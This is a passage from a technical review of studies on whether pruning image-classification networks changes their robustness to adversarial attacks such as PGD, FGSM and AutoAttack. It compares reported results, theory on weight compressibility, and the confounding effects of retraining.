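The next table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255 for SR-GKP and four of its competitors. FPGM, SFP and the ℓ1-norm method remove filters, and CC removes channels. The two pruning rates are approximate. Where the study reports results from several epochs of retraining, the table uses the epoch with the best clean accuracy.

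| Method | ResNet-32, 44% | ResNet-32, 62.5% | ResNet-56, 44% | ResNet-56, 62.5% | ResNet-110, 44% | ResNet-110, 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | 35.40 | 35.40 | 42.58 | 42.58 | 50.85 | 50.85 |
| SR-GKP | 32.01 | 25.98 | 43.85 | 32.01 | 48.86 | 45.44 |
| FPGM | 32.32 | 24.97 | 43.55 | 35.17 | 52.46 | 47.54 |
| SFP | 30.18 | 25.47 | 44.10 | 35.39 | 52.57 | 47.26 |
| ℓ1-norm | 28.91 | 24.52 | 41.79 | 33.61 | 44.86 | 41.28 |
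| CC | 30.40 | 30.87 | 37.85 | 35.40 | 38.24 | 36.32 |

At the lower rate, SR-GKP gained 1.3 points over its dense parent on ResNet-56 but lost 3.4 on ResNet-32 and 2.0 on ResNet-110. On a VGG-16, it gained 0.6. The robustness gained without adversarial training is therefore mostly an advantage over other pruned networks rather than over the dense network a user would start with. That advantage is also uneven, since two older filter-pruning methods, FPGM and SFP, did better on ResNet-110.

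At the higher rate, every pruned network in the study did worse than its dense parent under PGD, including those made with methods not shown here. Some had lost no clean accuracy. ResNet-110 pruned with CC scored 94.29% on clean images, against its parent's 94.26%, but its accuracy under PGD was more than 14 points lower than the parent's.

Zhong and colleagues also report a "superscore", which uses the best retraining epoch for each attack separately. This raises SR-GKP's ResNet-56 result from 43.85% to 44.85%. The dense network has only one reported epoch, so the comparison favours pruning. Even with this advantage, none of the ResNets pruned at the higher rate matched the dense networks they were pruned from under PGD.

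On ImageNet, pruning with SR-GKP raised accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 6.66% to 8.08% for a ResNet-50 the researchers had trained themselves, but lowered it from 9.27% to 7.85% for a publicly available one. Pruning the public network with SFP raised its accuracy under PGD to 11.00%, but reduced its clean accuracy from 76.13% to 58.50%.

The evidence for smoothness as the cause is thin. Zhong's group found that pruned ResNet-56s relied more on fine detail than the dense one. When they removed the coarser content of the test images at the middle of three thresholds, the dense network classified 50.77% correctly and three pruned networks between 55.47% and 57.49%. But one of the three, the ℓ1-norm network, was about four points more robust under PGD than either of the others, even though it relied on fine detail about as much as they did.

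When the researchers pruned by smoothness alone, removing the least smooth kernels, accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.1 was 24.95%, compared with 41.21% when they used the same filter groups but pruned by distance alone. An earlier grouped kernel method that ignores smoothness came within half a percentage point of SR-GKP's accuracy under PGD on ResNet-56.

### How strong was that PGD attack?

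Zhong's group ran PGD for only three steps of 2/255. If the attack started from the original image, it could change a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the full budget of 8/255. The scores are also high for networks trained on clean images. The group's dense VGG-16 kept 64.99% accuracy, whereas the ordinary networks of Mądry and colleagues kept less than 5% under seven steps with the same nominal budget.

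Another comparison in the same study makes those scores harder to trust. The researchers tested VGG-16 networks pruned with HARP, a method designed for adversarially trained networks (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023, *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*). Two of these networks had 20 epochs of adversarial training during pruning, then 300 epochs of retraining on clean images, and scored 3.30% and 0.05% under PGD. SR-GKP's network, which also finished with 300 epochs on clean images, scored 66.62%.

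A brief period of adversarial training should not leave a network so much more vulnerable. Other details of training probably explain the gap. The high-scoring networks, dense and pruned alike, may have had masked gradients, which cause PGD to miss adversarial examples. Small differences between their scores would then reveal little about robustness. The large losses from heavier pruning would be more reliable evidence, but they might partly reflect reduced masking. A longer PGD attack or AutoAttack could have settled the question.

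Pruning researchers use AutoAttack mainly on adversarially trained networks. Zhao and Wressnegger report that a PGD-trained ResNet18 had 43.59% accuracy under AutoAttack before pruning and 42.36% after HARP removed 99% of its weights. *S2AP* (2025), a newer method in the same tradition, also starts with networks that are already adversarially robust. Neither Merkle's group nor Zhong's ran AutoAttack on their naturally trained networks.

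### Other tests with PGD

Vora et al. did use both PGD and APGD, an improved version of PGD from AutoAttack. They generated the attack images from the dense networks. They removed between 10% and 50% of the filters from four kinds of naturally trained network, then fine-tuned the pruned networks.

Merkle and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.3 (about 77/255) for both attacks, nearly ten times the usual setting for CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the dense ResNet50 scored 7.8% and its ℓ2-pruned versions scored between 7.1% and 8.3%, all below the 10% expected from random guessing. Their finding that pruned and dense networks were comparably robust rests partly on this floor effect, at least for the iterative attacks. The few large differences, such as a rise from 7.4% to 18.3% for one lightly pruned MobileNet, could reflect adversarial images that transferred poorly between networks.

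The recent paper *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* reports FGSM and PGD tests of a naturally trained network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one after pruning. It doesn't include a naturally trained network that has been pruned, so it can't show whether pruning improves robustness without adversarial training.

In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, pruning made the simulated hopping robot more robust both with and without adversarial training. A walking robot's robustness rose at first, then collapsed once more than half of the weights were pruned, much as in the image classifiers.

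*Domain-Aware Pruning* reports the largest recent gains under PGD, in ResNet-50s with 80% of their weights removed. At similar sparsity, Merkle's ResNet18 had no gain left or was already losing robustness. Unlike Merkle's procedure, *Domain-Aware Pruning* freezes the weights of a trained network and learns only which to keep, favouring those whose gradients agree across several styles of image. The surviving weights aren't retrained, so further changes to them can't explain the gains.

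Learning the mask is still a form of training, with up to 100,000 steps on the original training images. It leaves other parts of the network unchanged, including the stored averages that rescale signals between layers. Removing four fifths of the weights without updating those averages could change the network's confidence, and therefore the gradients that FGSM and PGD depend on. The gains may be real, but a test with an attack that doesn't use gradients would make them much more convincing.

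## A 2025 argument that compressible networks are easier to attack

In the tests with PGD, heavily pruned networks often lost robustness while keeping their clean accuracy, but the researchers did not establish why. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an explanation in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, released in July 2025 and published at ICLR 2026. They argue that a network is easy to prune when its output depends mostly on a few neurons, or on a few directions in its weight matrices, and that an attacker can exploit those neurons or directions.

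Their theory is about how a trained network's weights are arranged, whether or not anyone prunes it. So most of their experiments compare unpruned networks that differ in how much pruning they could tolerate.

### Two kinds of compressibility

A list of numbers is compressible if its few largest entries account for nearly all of it. Let $v$ be the list, and let $v_k$ keep its $k$ largest entries in absolute value and replace the others with zeros. The share left in the tail is

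$$\tau = \frac{\|v - v_k\|_q}{\|v\|_q}$$

where $q$ selects the norm. With $q = 1$, the norm is the sum of the absolute values. A smaller $\tau$ means a more compressible list. For $(10, 2, 1, 1)$ and $k = 2$, the tail is 2 out of 14, so $\tau = 0.14$. The list $(6, 6, 1, 1)$ has the same $\tau$, although its two large entries are equal. A second number, the spread $\beta$, captures the difference. It is the relative drop from the largest entry to the $k$-th largest, which is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

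For neuron compressibility, $v$ contains the sum of the absolute weights in each row of a layer's weight matrix $W$. Each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. If a few rows dominate, the others can be pruned. In convolutional layers, filters take the place of rows.

For spectral compressibility, $v$ contains the singular values of $W$, which are the factors by which $W$ stretches a particular set of perpendicular input directions. If only a few are large, the product of two much smaller matrices can approximate $W$. This is low-rank compression rather than pruning, but it is a good starting point because the mathematics is simpler.

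### From a dominant direction to an adversarial example

Multiplying every weight by ten makes a layer ten times as sensitive but leaves $\tau$ unchanged. Barsbey and colleagues therefore separate the arrangement of the weights from their total size, which they measure by the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared weights. For an $L_2$ attack, the most that a layer can stretch a change to its input is its largest singular value, $\|W\|_2$. If the matrix has $h$ rows and columns, then

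$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

For a fixed total size, the right-hand side grows as the tail shrinks and as the spread among the dominant entries increases. The table uses two-by-two matrices with their singular values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In every case $\|W\|_F$ is 7.07 and $k = 1$, which makes $\beta$ zero.

| Singular values | Tail share $\tau$ | Lower bound | Largest stretch | Upper bound |
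|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.125 | 6.96 | 7.00 | 8.75 |
| 7.07 and 0 | 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 10.00 |

The upper bound doubles, but the true stretch rises by only 41%. The largest singular value can never exceed $\|W\|_F$, so the upper bound in the last two rows is weaker than this limit. The lower bound, which the paper gives in its appendix as $\sqrt{(1-h\tau^2)/k}\;\|W\|_F$, supports the argument better because it guarantees that a layer with a fixed total size and a single dominant direction is more sensitive.

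Suppose the input is $(1, 1)$ and the attacker shifts the first coordinate by 0.1. Without the attack, the balanced matrix outputs $(5, 5)$ and the unbalanced one $(7, 1)$, both of length 7.07. The attack moves the balanced matrix's output by 0.5, or 7% of its length, and the unbalanced matrix's output by 0.7, or 10%. For the input $(0, 1)$, the outputs are $(0, 5)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the same attack changes them by 10% and 70%. For $(1, 0)$, it changes both outputs by 10%, because the unbalanced matrix amplifies the input as much as the attack. Concentration therefore increases vulnerability most when the information needed to classify an image lies outside the dominant directions.

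For a whole network, the stretches multiply. Barsbey and colleagues prove the following for fully connected ReLU networks that distinguish two classes:

$$R_{\text{adv}} \le R + \epsilon\,\|c\|_2 \prod_{l=1}^{\lambda}\left[\frac{1-\tau_l}{1-\beta_l}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k_l}\,\|W_l\|_F\right]\prod_{l=1}^{\lambda-1}A_l$$

$R$ is the average loss on clean inputs, and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss under the worst attack with an $L_2$ budget of $\epsilon$. The network has $\lambda$ hidden layers, indexed by $l$, and the vector $c$ contains the weights of the final classifier. Each alignment term $A_l$ is at most 1 and measures how closely the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up. If one layer amplifies a change in a direction that the next layer suppresses, the change does not affect the output.

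A higher upper bound on the damage does not prove that more damage occurs. Guo's linear theorem had the same problem. In a test on MNIST with digits grouped into 0–4 and 5–9, the bound was about ten times the measured increase in loss. But the two rose and fell together across networks of different compressibility, so the bound was useful for ranking the networks by that increase. The alignment terms showed no consistent trend.

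### Experiments with naturally trained networks

The researchers first trained networks with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They added a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which concentrates the layer in fewer directions, and reset the total size of the layer's weights after every training step. The more compressible networks tolerated more pruning but lost a lot of accuracy under attack. Attacks also lined up with the dominant directions and changed the hidden layer's output by a larger fraction of its length. Unlike a bound on sensitivity alone, this measurement accounts for how strongly the network responds to the clean image.

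They then moved to larger networks:

- a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units, and a ResNet18, on CIFAR-10;
- a VGG16 on CIFAR-100;
- a WideResNet-101-2 on SVHN.

They increased neuron compressibility with a penalty that favours a few strong rows, and spectral compressibility by restricting the rank of the weight matrices. Their main attack was AutoPGD, the improved PGD from AutoAttack, with budgets of 2/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.125 in $L_2$, a quarter of those they used for networks adversarially trained from the start. The smaller budgets were sensible because a vision transformer trained without adversarial examples had 11.1% accuracy at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

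Robust accuracy fell as either kind of compressibility increased. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy also fell, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the whole decline. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the pattern was the same under FGSM, the full AutoAttack and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Gradient masking is therefore less likely to explain this result than those of the pruning studies that used only gradient-based attacks.

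Two further experiments support the proposed mechanism. The first tested universal adversarial examples, which are single changes that fool a network on many different images. Concentrating the weights in fewer neurons made networks vulnerable to such changes, whereas increasing the total size of the weights made them vulnerable only to attacks built for individual images. This would be expected if concentration creates directions that are dangerous for every input. In the second experiment, ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 were each given a new linear classifier for CIFAR-10, and the more compressible networks were again less robust.

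These are the paper's most relevant results for pruning without adversarial training, but they are indirect. The networks differ because of penalties and rank limits applied during training. None of them was pruned before the attack, so there is no dense original to compare them with.

The appendix gives exact figures for two pretrained transformers, a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN. The next table shows accuracy in percent as the penalty for neuron compressibility increases.

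| Penalty | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The strongest penalty lowered the Swin Transformer's accuracy by 1.4 points on clean images and 30.1 points under attack. Weak penalties did little harm to either network. The appendix does not restate the attack budget beside these figures, or whether the fine-tuning included adversarial examples, so the results are not clear evidence about networks trained without such examples.

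### Experiments with adversarially trained networks

Compressibility still reduced robustness after adversarial training. The researchers took two naturally trained ResNet18s, one ordinary and one with a strong neuron penalty, and fine-tuned both on mixtures of clean and adversarial images for ten epochs. Changing the mixture traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy in both networks, but the ordinary network kept its advantage throughout. When they trained ResNet18s adversarially from the start and tested them at the full attack budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, the networks were more robust overall, but compressibility reduced their robustness much as before.

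They also pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18s, again one ordinary and one compressible. The ordinary network was more robust before pruning but deteriorated sharply as they removed filters. The compressible one deteriorated considerably less, but it did not match the ordinary network's unpruned accuracy at any level of pruning, with or without an attack. A developer who plans to prune heavily may therefore prefer the compressible network, even though it is less robust before pruning.

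Barsbey and colleagues found that two changes helped a compressible network retain its performance. One was pruning every layer to the same tail share instead of removing the same fraction of each layer. The other was adding a training penalty that kept the strongest 5% of filters in each layer similar in size, which reduces $\beta$.

### Retraining after pruning

One appendix experiment comes closer to the usual procedure of pruning and then retraining. The researchers started with a ResNet18 they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't test pruning without adversarial training. They removed filters from each layer and retrained the network until its accuracy on clean validation images stopped improving. The more they pruned, the further robustness after retraining fell, and it fell much faster than clean accuracy. They conclude that retraining is a separate source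 of vulnerability.

Retraining on clean images might undo some of the earlier adversarial training, and a naturally trained network has none to undo. The researchers partly answered this objection by also retraining on adversarial examples, and they found the same pattern.

The faster fall relative to clean accuracy also doesn't mean that retraining made the networks less robust. Suppose pruning leaves a network with 30% clean accuracy and 15% robust accuracy, and retraining raises these to 90% and 35%. The gap grows from 15 to 55 percentage points, even though robust accuracy more than doubles. A badly damaged network has too little clean accuracy for a large gap, so repairing the damage can widen the gap by itself.

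### Can the 2018 claim also be true?

Guo and colleagues claimed in their NIPS paper that sparsity makes a deep network less sensitive, while Barsbey and colleagues claim that compressibility makes it more sensitive. Both arguments bound a network's sensitivity by a product of measures of its layers' weights. *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, the follow-up to Guo's theory, uses the product of the layers' norms directly. The two groups disagree about how those norms change when a network becomes sparse or compressible.

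Guo's theorem assumes that individual weights are removed at random and the rest keep their values, so the total size of the weights falls. The 2025 argument compares networks with the same total size and concentrates it in whole neurons or a few directions. For an $L_\infty$ attack, a layer's sensitivity is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The next table shows how much these different assumptions matter for a small dense matrix with four weights of 1. Its last column enlarges the remaining weights until the Frobenius norm returns to its original value of 2.

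| Weights kept | Sensitivity after deletion | Sensitivity after enlarging the rest |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 2 |
| One whole neuron (first row) | 2 | 2.83 |
| One weight in each row (diagonal) | 1 | 1.41 |

After a neuron is deleted, the layer becomes more sensitive only if the remaining neuron's weights grow, as they can during training or retraining. Scattered deletion leaves the layer less sensitive in both columns. The two claims can therefore both be true, but the sensitivity figures alone don't determine robustness, which also depends on the margin between classes.

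The $L_\infty$ version of the 2025 bound contains the same distinction. It replaces $\sqrt{h}$ with $\sqrt{hk_r} + h\tau_r$, where $k_r$ and $\tau_r$ describe the compressibility of the weights within a single row. Having fewer large weights in each row lowers the bound. In the experiments, a penalty that favoured scattered sparsity offset some of the harm from neuron compressibility under $L_\infty$ attacks, but it didn't help against $L_2$ attacks on spectrally compressible networks. This matches Guo's results for linear classifiers better than those for deep networks, which gained robustness in both norms.

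The effect on robustness also depends on the degree of compression. As neuron compressibility increased, ResNet18 and WideResNet at first became slightly more robust, but VGG16 didn't. According to *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), sparsity can likewise help by limiting sensitivity, but robustness drops sharply when sparsity is high. The condition number in the title is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. In the earlier example, it rises from 1 to 7 when the singular values change from 5 and 5 to 7 and 1.

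This account only partly fits earlier pruning studies. It could explain why filter pruning did more harm under FGSM than weight pruning in Luyu Wang's CIFAR-10 networks, but the group's MNIST networks showed the reverse. It also doesn't predict the high $L_2$ robustness of Merkle's filter-pruned networks, if that result is real.

Barsbey and colleagues also examined grouped kernel pruning, which Zhong's group promoted as a way to gain robustness without adversarial training. They pruned a ResNet18 this way, also without adversarial training, and its layers had smaller $L_\infty$ norms than those of a network pruned by ordinary filter pruning. Smaller norms could explain why grouped kernel pruning sometimes preserves more robustness than filter pruning. Testing that would require changing the norms while keeping the pruning pattern the same.

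## What retraining changes, and whether it explains the disagreement

Barsbey and colleagues regard retraining as a source of vulnerability. Pavlitska and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a pruned network loses much of its robustness without retraining. As support, they point out that the two teams reporting a benefit, Guo's group and the pair Jordao and Pedrini, both retrained their networks. If the teams that found harm had not retrained theirs, retraining could explain the conflict.

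### Pruning without retraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, adversarially trained ResNet18s of several widths on CIFAR-10, then removed some of their filters. Without retraining, almost every pruned network had 10% accuracy both on clean images and under attack. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label also scores 10%, and no attack can lower that score. These networks had stopped working as classifiers, so their scores are not evidence that pruning makes a working network easier to attack.

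The pruning was also severe. Even the mildest cut removed half the filters in each layer, which leaves about a quarter of the weights because each remaining filter also loses half its input channels. Adversarially trained networks may be especially sensitive to pruning. Ye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained VGG-16 had fewer weights near zero than a naturally trained one, so fewer could be removed safely. Without retraining, Han and colleagues could remove about two thirds of a naturally trained AlexNet's individual weights before accuracy fell.

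Jordao and Pedrini removed one filter at a time, restoring each one before removing the next, and measured accuracy on clean and altered images. They left all the other weights unchanged. When they allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to one point, 80.36% of the filters raised accuracy under FGSM when removed, and 39.88% raised accuracy on images with a black square in the centre. When they allowed no loss, the shares fell to 8.04% and 3.07%. Removing a whole layer never improved robustness without some loss of clean accuracy. Even when they allowed a one-point loss, removal helped for fewer than 20% of the layers on any of the tests.

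This experiment is more relevant than Ye's, because the networks were naturally trained and still worked after the deletion. But Jordao and Pedrini counted any filter whose deletion led to even one more correct image in the test set, and they did not report the sizes of the improvements. The effects of deleting single filters also may not add up when many are deleted at once.

The 80% figure is still higher than we would expect if each removal moved FGSM accuracy up or down at random. This network may have been unusually weak under FGSM, so that almost any small disturbance would have helped. Adding a little random noise to each filter, instead of removing it, would have been a good way to check this.

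The third piece of evidence comes from *HYDRA* (2020), a pruning method by Sehwag and colleagues. It gives each weight an importance score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent on a robust training objective. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Sehwag's team found highly robust sub-networks even inside non-robust networks.

Deleting the right weights can therefore make a network more robust. The method finds those weights with adversarial examples, so it is a restricted form of adversarial training that can only switch weights off. In a network with a million weights, that still leaves a million on-or-off choices, enough to fit a great deal. Magnitude pruning chooses weights without using adversarial examples, so the existence of a robust sub-network is no reason to think that magnitude pruning would find one.

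### Restoring accuracy and adding robustness

Let $R$ be robust accuracy, $D$ the dense network and $P$ the pruned network before retraining. A plus sign marks a network after the extra training. The benefit of retraining a pruned network is $R(P^{+}) - R(P)$, which is usually large. The claim that pruning improves robustness concerns a different quantity, and that quantity has two parts:

$$R(P^{+}) - R(D) = \underbrace{R(P^{+}) - R(D^{+})}_{\text{removing weights}} + \underbrace{R(D^{+}) - R(D)}_{\text{extra training}}$$

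Ye and colleagues' results after retraining show how much these can differ. The table gives percent accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 for networks pruned to half their width. A width of 16 is the ordinary ResNet18. The last column is for networks that had the smaller width from the start.

| Width before and after | Dense parent | Pruned and retrained | Small network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
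| 2 to 1 | 42.45 | 38.05 | 34.40 |
| 4 to 2 | 44.99 | 43.09 | 42.45 |
| 8 to 4 | 47.28 | 45.19 | 44.99 |
| 16 to 8 | 49.31 | 46.40 | 47.28 |

The appendix with these results does not specify the type of retraining, but the retraining was almost certainly adversarial, because every ResNet the group trained on clean images alone had 0.00% accuracy under PGD.

Retraining typically raised robust accuracy from about 10% to between 38% and 46%, but each pruned network remained two to four points less robust than its parent. Three of the four pruned networks were more robust than a network of the same size trained from scratch.

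Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because a network stuck at 10% on both tests would have a ratio of 100%. The ordinary ResNet18 had a ratio of only 57% after being pruned to half its width and retrained.

### Four ways to set the remaining weights

Jordao and Pedrini compared their usual retraining with three alternatives, all on clean images. Two trained the pruned ResNet56 from new random weights, one for as many epochs as the unpruned network and the other for twice as many. The third used a "winning ticket", a term from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense network contains small sub-networks that train well from their original initial weights. Jordao and Pedrini instead started from the weights that the unpruned network had reached at epoch 50.

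The table shows changes in accuracy relative to the dense network, in percentage points. The clean-accuracy figures are calculated from the gaps that Jordao and Pedrini report between methods.

| Method | FGSM | Occlusion | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from final weights | +3.68 | +2.76 | +1.58 | +0.60 |
| From scratch, same epochs | +3.64 | −0.71 | +1.25 | +0.32 |
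| From scratch, twice the epochs | +1.64 | −0.60 | +1.72 | −0.09 |
| Winning ticket | +1.40 | −5.41 | +1.13 | +0.59 |

They conclude that retraining works best, and on average it does. But its lead over the first from-scratch network comes almost entirely from results on the black square. Under FGSM, the two differ by 0.04 percentage points, or about four images in 10,000.

The from-scratch network inherited no weights from its dense parent and trained for no more epochs, yet its FGSM accuracy rose about as much. If that result is reliable, the gain required neither inherited weights nor extra epochs. Perhaps a ResNet56 with a tenth fewer filters is more robust, or perhaps the single dense network used in all these comparisons was unusually weak. Training a second dense ResNet56 from different random weights would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

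The two from-scratch networks also differ by two points under FGSM, although they have the same architecture. Changing the training run or schedule can therefore shift results by about as much as the effects in dispute.

Training schedules also strongly affect clean accuracy. Le and Hua (2021) found in *Network Pruning That Matters* that randomly pruned networks retrained with a large learning rate could be more accurate than carefully pruned ones retrained conventionally.

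Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) make a similar comparison for robustness in *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity*. They pruned a ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, by magnitude or at random. They used either a step learning-rate schedule, which lowers the rate abruptly at set times, or a cosine schedule, which lowers it smoothly. The table shows percent accuracy under PGD, apparently with perturbations of up to 2/255.

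| Computation removed | Magnitude, step | Magnitude, cosine | Random, step | Random, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 11.94 | 10.79 | 11.94 | 10.79 |
| 20% | 13.58 | 11.69 | 11.76 | 10.81 |
| 52% | 12.67 | 11.01 | 12.14 | 10.42 |
| 75% | 13.30 | 9.57 | 10.84 | 8.89 |

After magnitude pruning removed three quarters of the computation, the network was 1.4 points more robust than its parent under the step schedule and 1.2 points less robust under the cosine schedule. Two teams could therefore use the same pruning rule, sparsity and PGD attack but report opposite effects because they retrained with different schedules. The differences are small, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs, so some of them may be due to chance.

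### Clean and adversarial retraining

Retraining on clean images can reduce the robustness a network gained from adversarial training. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) pruned filters from adversarially trained networks and retrained them on clean images. Clean accuracy recovered, but robustness fell significantly. Retraining on adversarial examples improved robust accuracy in all cases, including for networks that had started with ordinary training.

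*Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports a more extreme case, in which a large adversarially trained network for CIFAR-100 lost all its robustness to AutoAttack at a compression rate of only 2 when it was pruned without adversarial examples. Effective pruning methods adjust the weights while they prune, so the deletion may not have been the main cause. The paper's own method also generates no adversarial examples, but it uses the robust parent network. It preserved robustness about as well as adversarial pruning methods did and trained four to seven times faster.

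Bai and colleagues tested naturally trained networks, which have no such robustness to lose. They pruned three kinds of network by magnitude, removing 64% to 84% of the computation, and compared ordinary retraining with their own method, which retrains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and prunes sensitive layers less. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and dataset | PGD, dense | PGD, clean retraining | PGD, mixed retraining | FGSM, dense | FGSM, clean retraining | FGSM, mixed retraining |
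|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10.09 | 8.37 | 19.38 | 47.24 | 45.29 | 71.47 |
| MobileViT, CIFAR-10 | 21.00 | 16.75 | 24.84 | 52.10 | 41.92 | 57.73 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 15.28 | 9.89 | 19.43 | 50.87 | 44.47 | 63.13 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.15 | 12.27 | 31.97 | 20.82 | 18.93 | 37.72 |
| MobileViT, CIFAR-100 | 19.03 | 16.37 | 27.58 | 19.88 | 15.85 | 25.72 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 18.71 | 13.63 | 27.31 | 24.35 | 19.11 | 33.96 |

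After clean retraining, every pruned network was less robust than its parent under both attacks, even though retraining had restored most of the clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, for example, was within a point of its parent on clean images. Retraining is therefore not enough to guarantee that pruning improves robustness, at least when the pruning is this heavy.

Mixed retraining left every pruned network more robust than its dense parent, but the adversarial examples probably account for most of the gain. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues also combined ordinary magnitude pruning with adversarial retraining, at the same reduction in computation as the clean case. Accuracy under PGD rose from 9.89% to 18.86%, and their layer-by-layer method added only 0.57 points more. The dense networks in the table had no adversarial retraining, so comparing the pruned networks with them can't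 show that pruning helped.

The share of adversarial images also matters. For a pruned ResNet-56, raising it from zero to 20% increased accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 44.25% to 66.81% and reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.35 points. With adversarial images only, the network had 46.49% accuracy under PGD but 23.00% on clean images. An attacker could have caused more errors by leaving the images unchanged, so the PGD score greatly overstates that network's robustness.

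Whether a pruned and retrained network is more robust than the dense one can depend on the attack. After pruning and clean retraining, one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was more accurate than the dense network under FGSM (49.19% versus 40.02%) but less accurate under PGD (10.78% versus 12.45%). The 10.78% figure needs some caution because the paper reports the same value for a ResNet-18 that was pruned and retrained differently.

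### The missing dense network

None of the main studies on either side reports a dense network that received the same extra training as the pruned ones. Luyu Wang's pruned MNIST network, for example, was trained for twice as many epochs as its parent. Ye and colleagues doubled the training time for networks trained from scratch if the loss was still falling at the end, which helps make the comparison with small networks fair but doesn't address the comparison with dense parents.

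The omission could bias the results in either direction. If extra clean training makes networks more robust, the positive studies have overstated the benefit of pruning and the negative ones have understated the harm. If it makes them less robust, the reverse is true.

Random pruning can partly substitute for the missing control, because it involves the same retraining but removes weights chosen at random. In Merkle and colleagues' experiments, ResNet18s had 84.96% clean accuracy before pruning, 87.05% after losing a random half of their weights, and 86.20% after losing 15 of every 16. The additional training probably caused much of this improvement, though having fewer weights may also have reduced overfitting. Evidently, more training could still help even though the dense networks had been trained until they stopped improving.

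Bai and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet networks allow the same comparison under attack. Removing 20% of the computation at random raised clean accuracy by 1.17 points with the step schedule and 1.24 with the cosine schedule, while accuracy under PGD changed by only −0.18 and +0.02 points. Magnitude pruning raised clean accuracy by slightly less, but it raised accuracy under PGD by 1.64 and 0.90 points.

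This is some of the better evidence that light pruning can help by itself. Both kinds of pruned network had the same chance to benefit from extra training, but only the magnitude-pruned one became noticeably more robust. The evidence isn't conclusive, because random deletion may have done damage that cancelled any benefit from the extra training. Comparing the pruned networks with a dense network trained for longer would have settled the question.

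### Did the negative studies skip retraining?

Both positive studies retrained their pruned networks, but this supports the inference that Pavlitska and colleagues draw only if the negative studies did not retrain, or if the positive studies also tested their pruned networks without retraining. The next table includes the four studies behind the review's summary and four others that compared pruned networks with naturally trained parents.

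| Study | Reported effect of pruning | Retraining on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Luyu Wang's group | Harm | 10 epochs on MNIST; almost certainly on CIFAR-10 too |
| Gui and colleagues | Harm | Until convergence |
| Guo and colleagues | Benefit, then collapse | After each of 16 rounds |
| Jordao and Pedrini | Mostly benefit | 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, 12 on ImageNet |
| Siyue Wang's group | Benefit | After each of 20 rounds |
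| Merkle and colleagues | Slight benefit, then harm | To convergence after each halving |
| Zhong and colleagues | Mixed, then harm | About 300 epochs for most methods |
| Bai and colleagues | Mostly harm | Yes |

Both negative studies retrained their pruned networks too, so whether a study retrained can't explain why their results differ from those of Guo's group and of Jordao and Pedrini. This may have been missed because the review doesn't mention whether the naturally trained networks in the Wang manuscript were retrained.

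The amount and type of retraining could still contribute to the disagreement. A network that has lost 98% of its weights at once, like Luyu Wang's on MNIST, may need more than ten epochs to recover its robustness, even if its clean accuracy recovers sooner. No one has tested this by retraining the same pruned network for different lengths of time and attacking it at each stage.

Pavlitska and colleagues also make a more modest observation, that most networks were more robust after retraining than without it. Ye and colleagues' results support this for heavily pruned, adversarially trained networks. For lightly pruned, naturally trained networks, the little evidence available suggests the opposite. *Domain-Aware Pruning* reported gains without retraining the surviving weights. Across the review's two positive studies, the only experiment without retraining removed single filters. Most removals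 that lowered clean accuracy by up to one percentage point made the network more robust to FGSM.

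## What attack suites without PGD can and cannot show

Neither Guo's group nor Jordao and Pedrini used PGD, but their tests otherwise differed greatly, and their results support different claims.

Guo and colleagues used the iterative attacks DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner for $L_2$ but only single-step attacks for $L_\infty$. Jordao and Pedrini's only gradient attack was FGSM.

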